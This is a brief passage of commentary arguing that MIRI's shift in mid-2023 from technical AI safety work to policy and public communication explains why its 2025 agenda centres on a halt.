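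MIRI's history probably explains why its 2025 agenda centres on a halt better than changes in the price of training do. The institute had worked mainly on the technical problem of making AI safe before it began moving towards policy and public communication in mid-2023, and its staff were already worried about extinction when it made that move.
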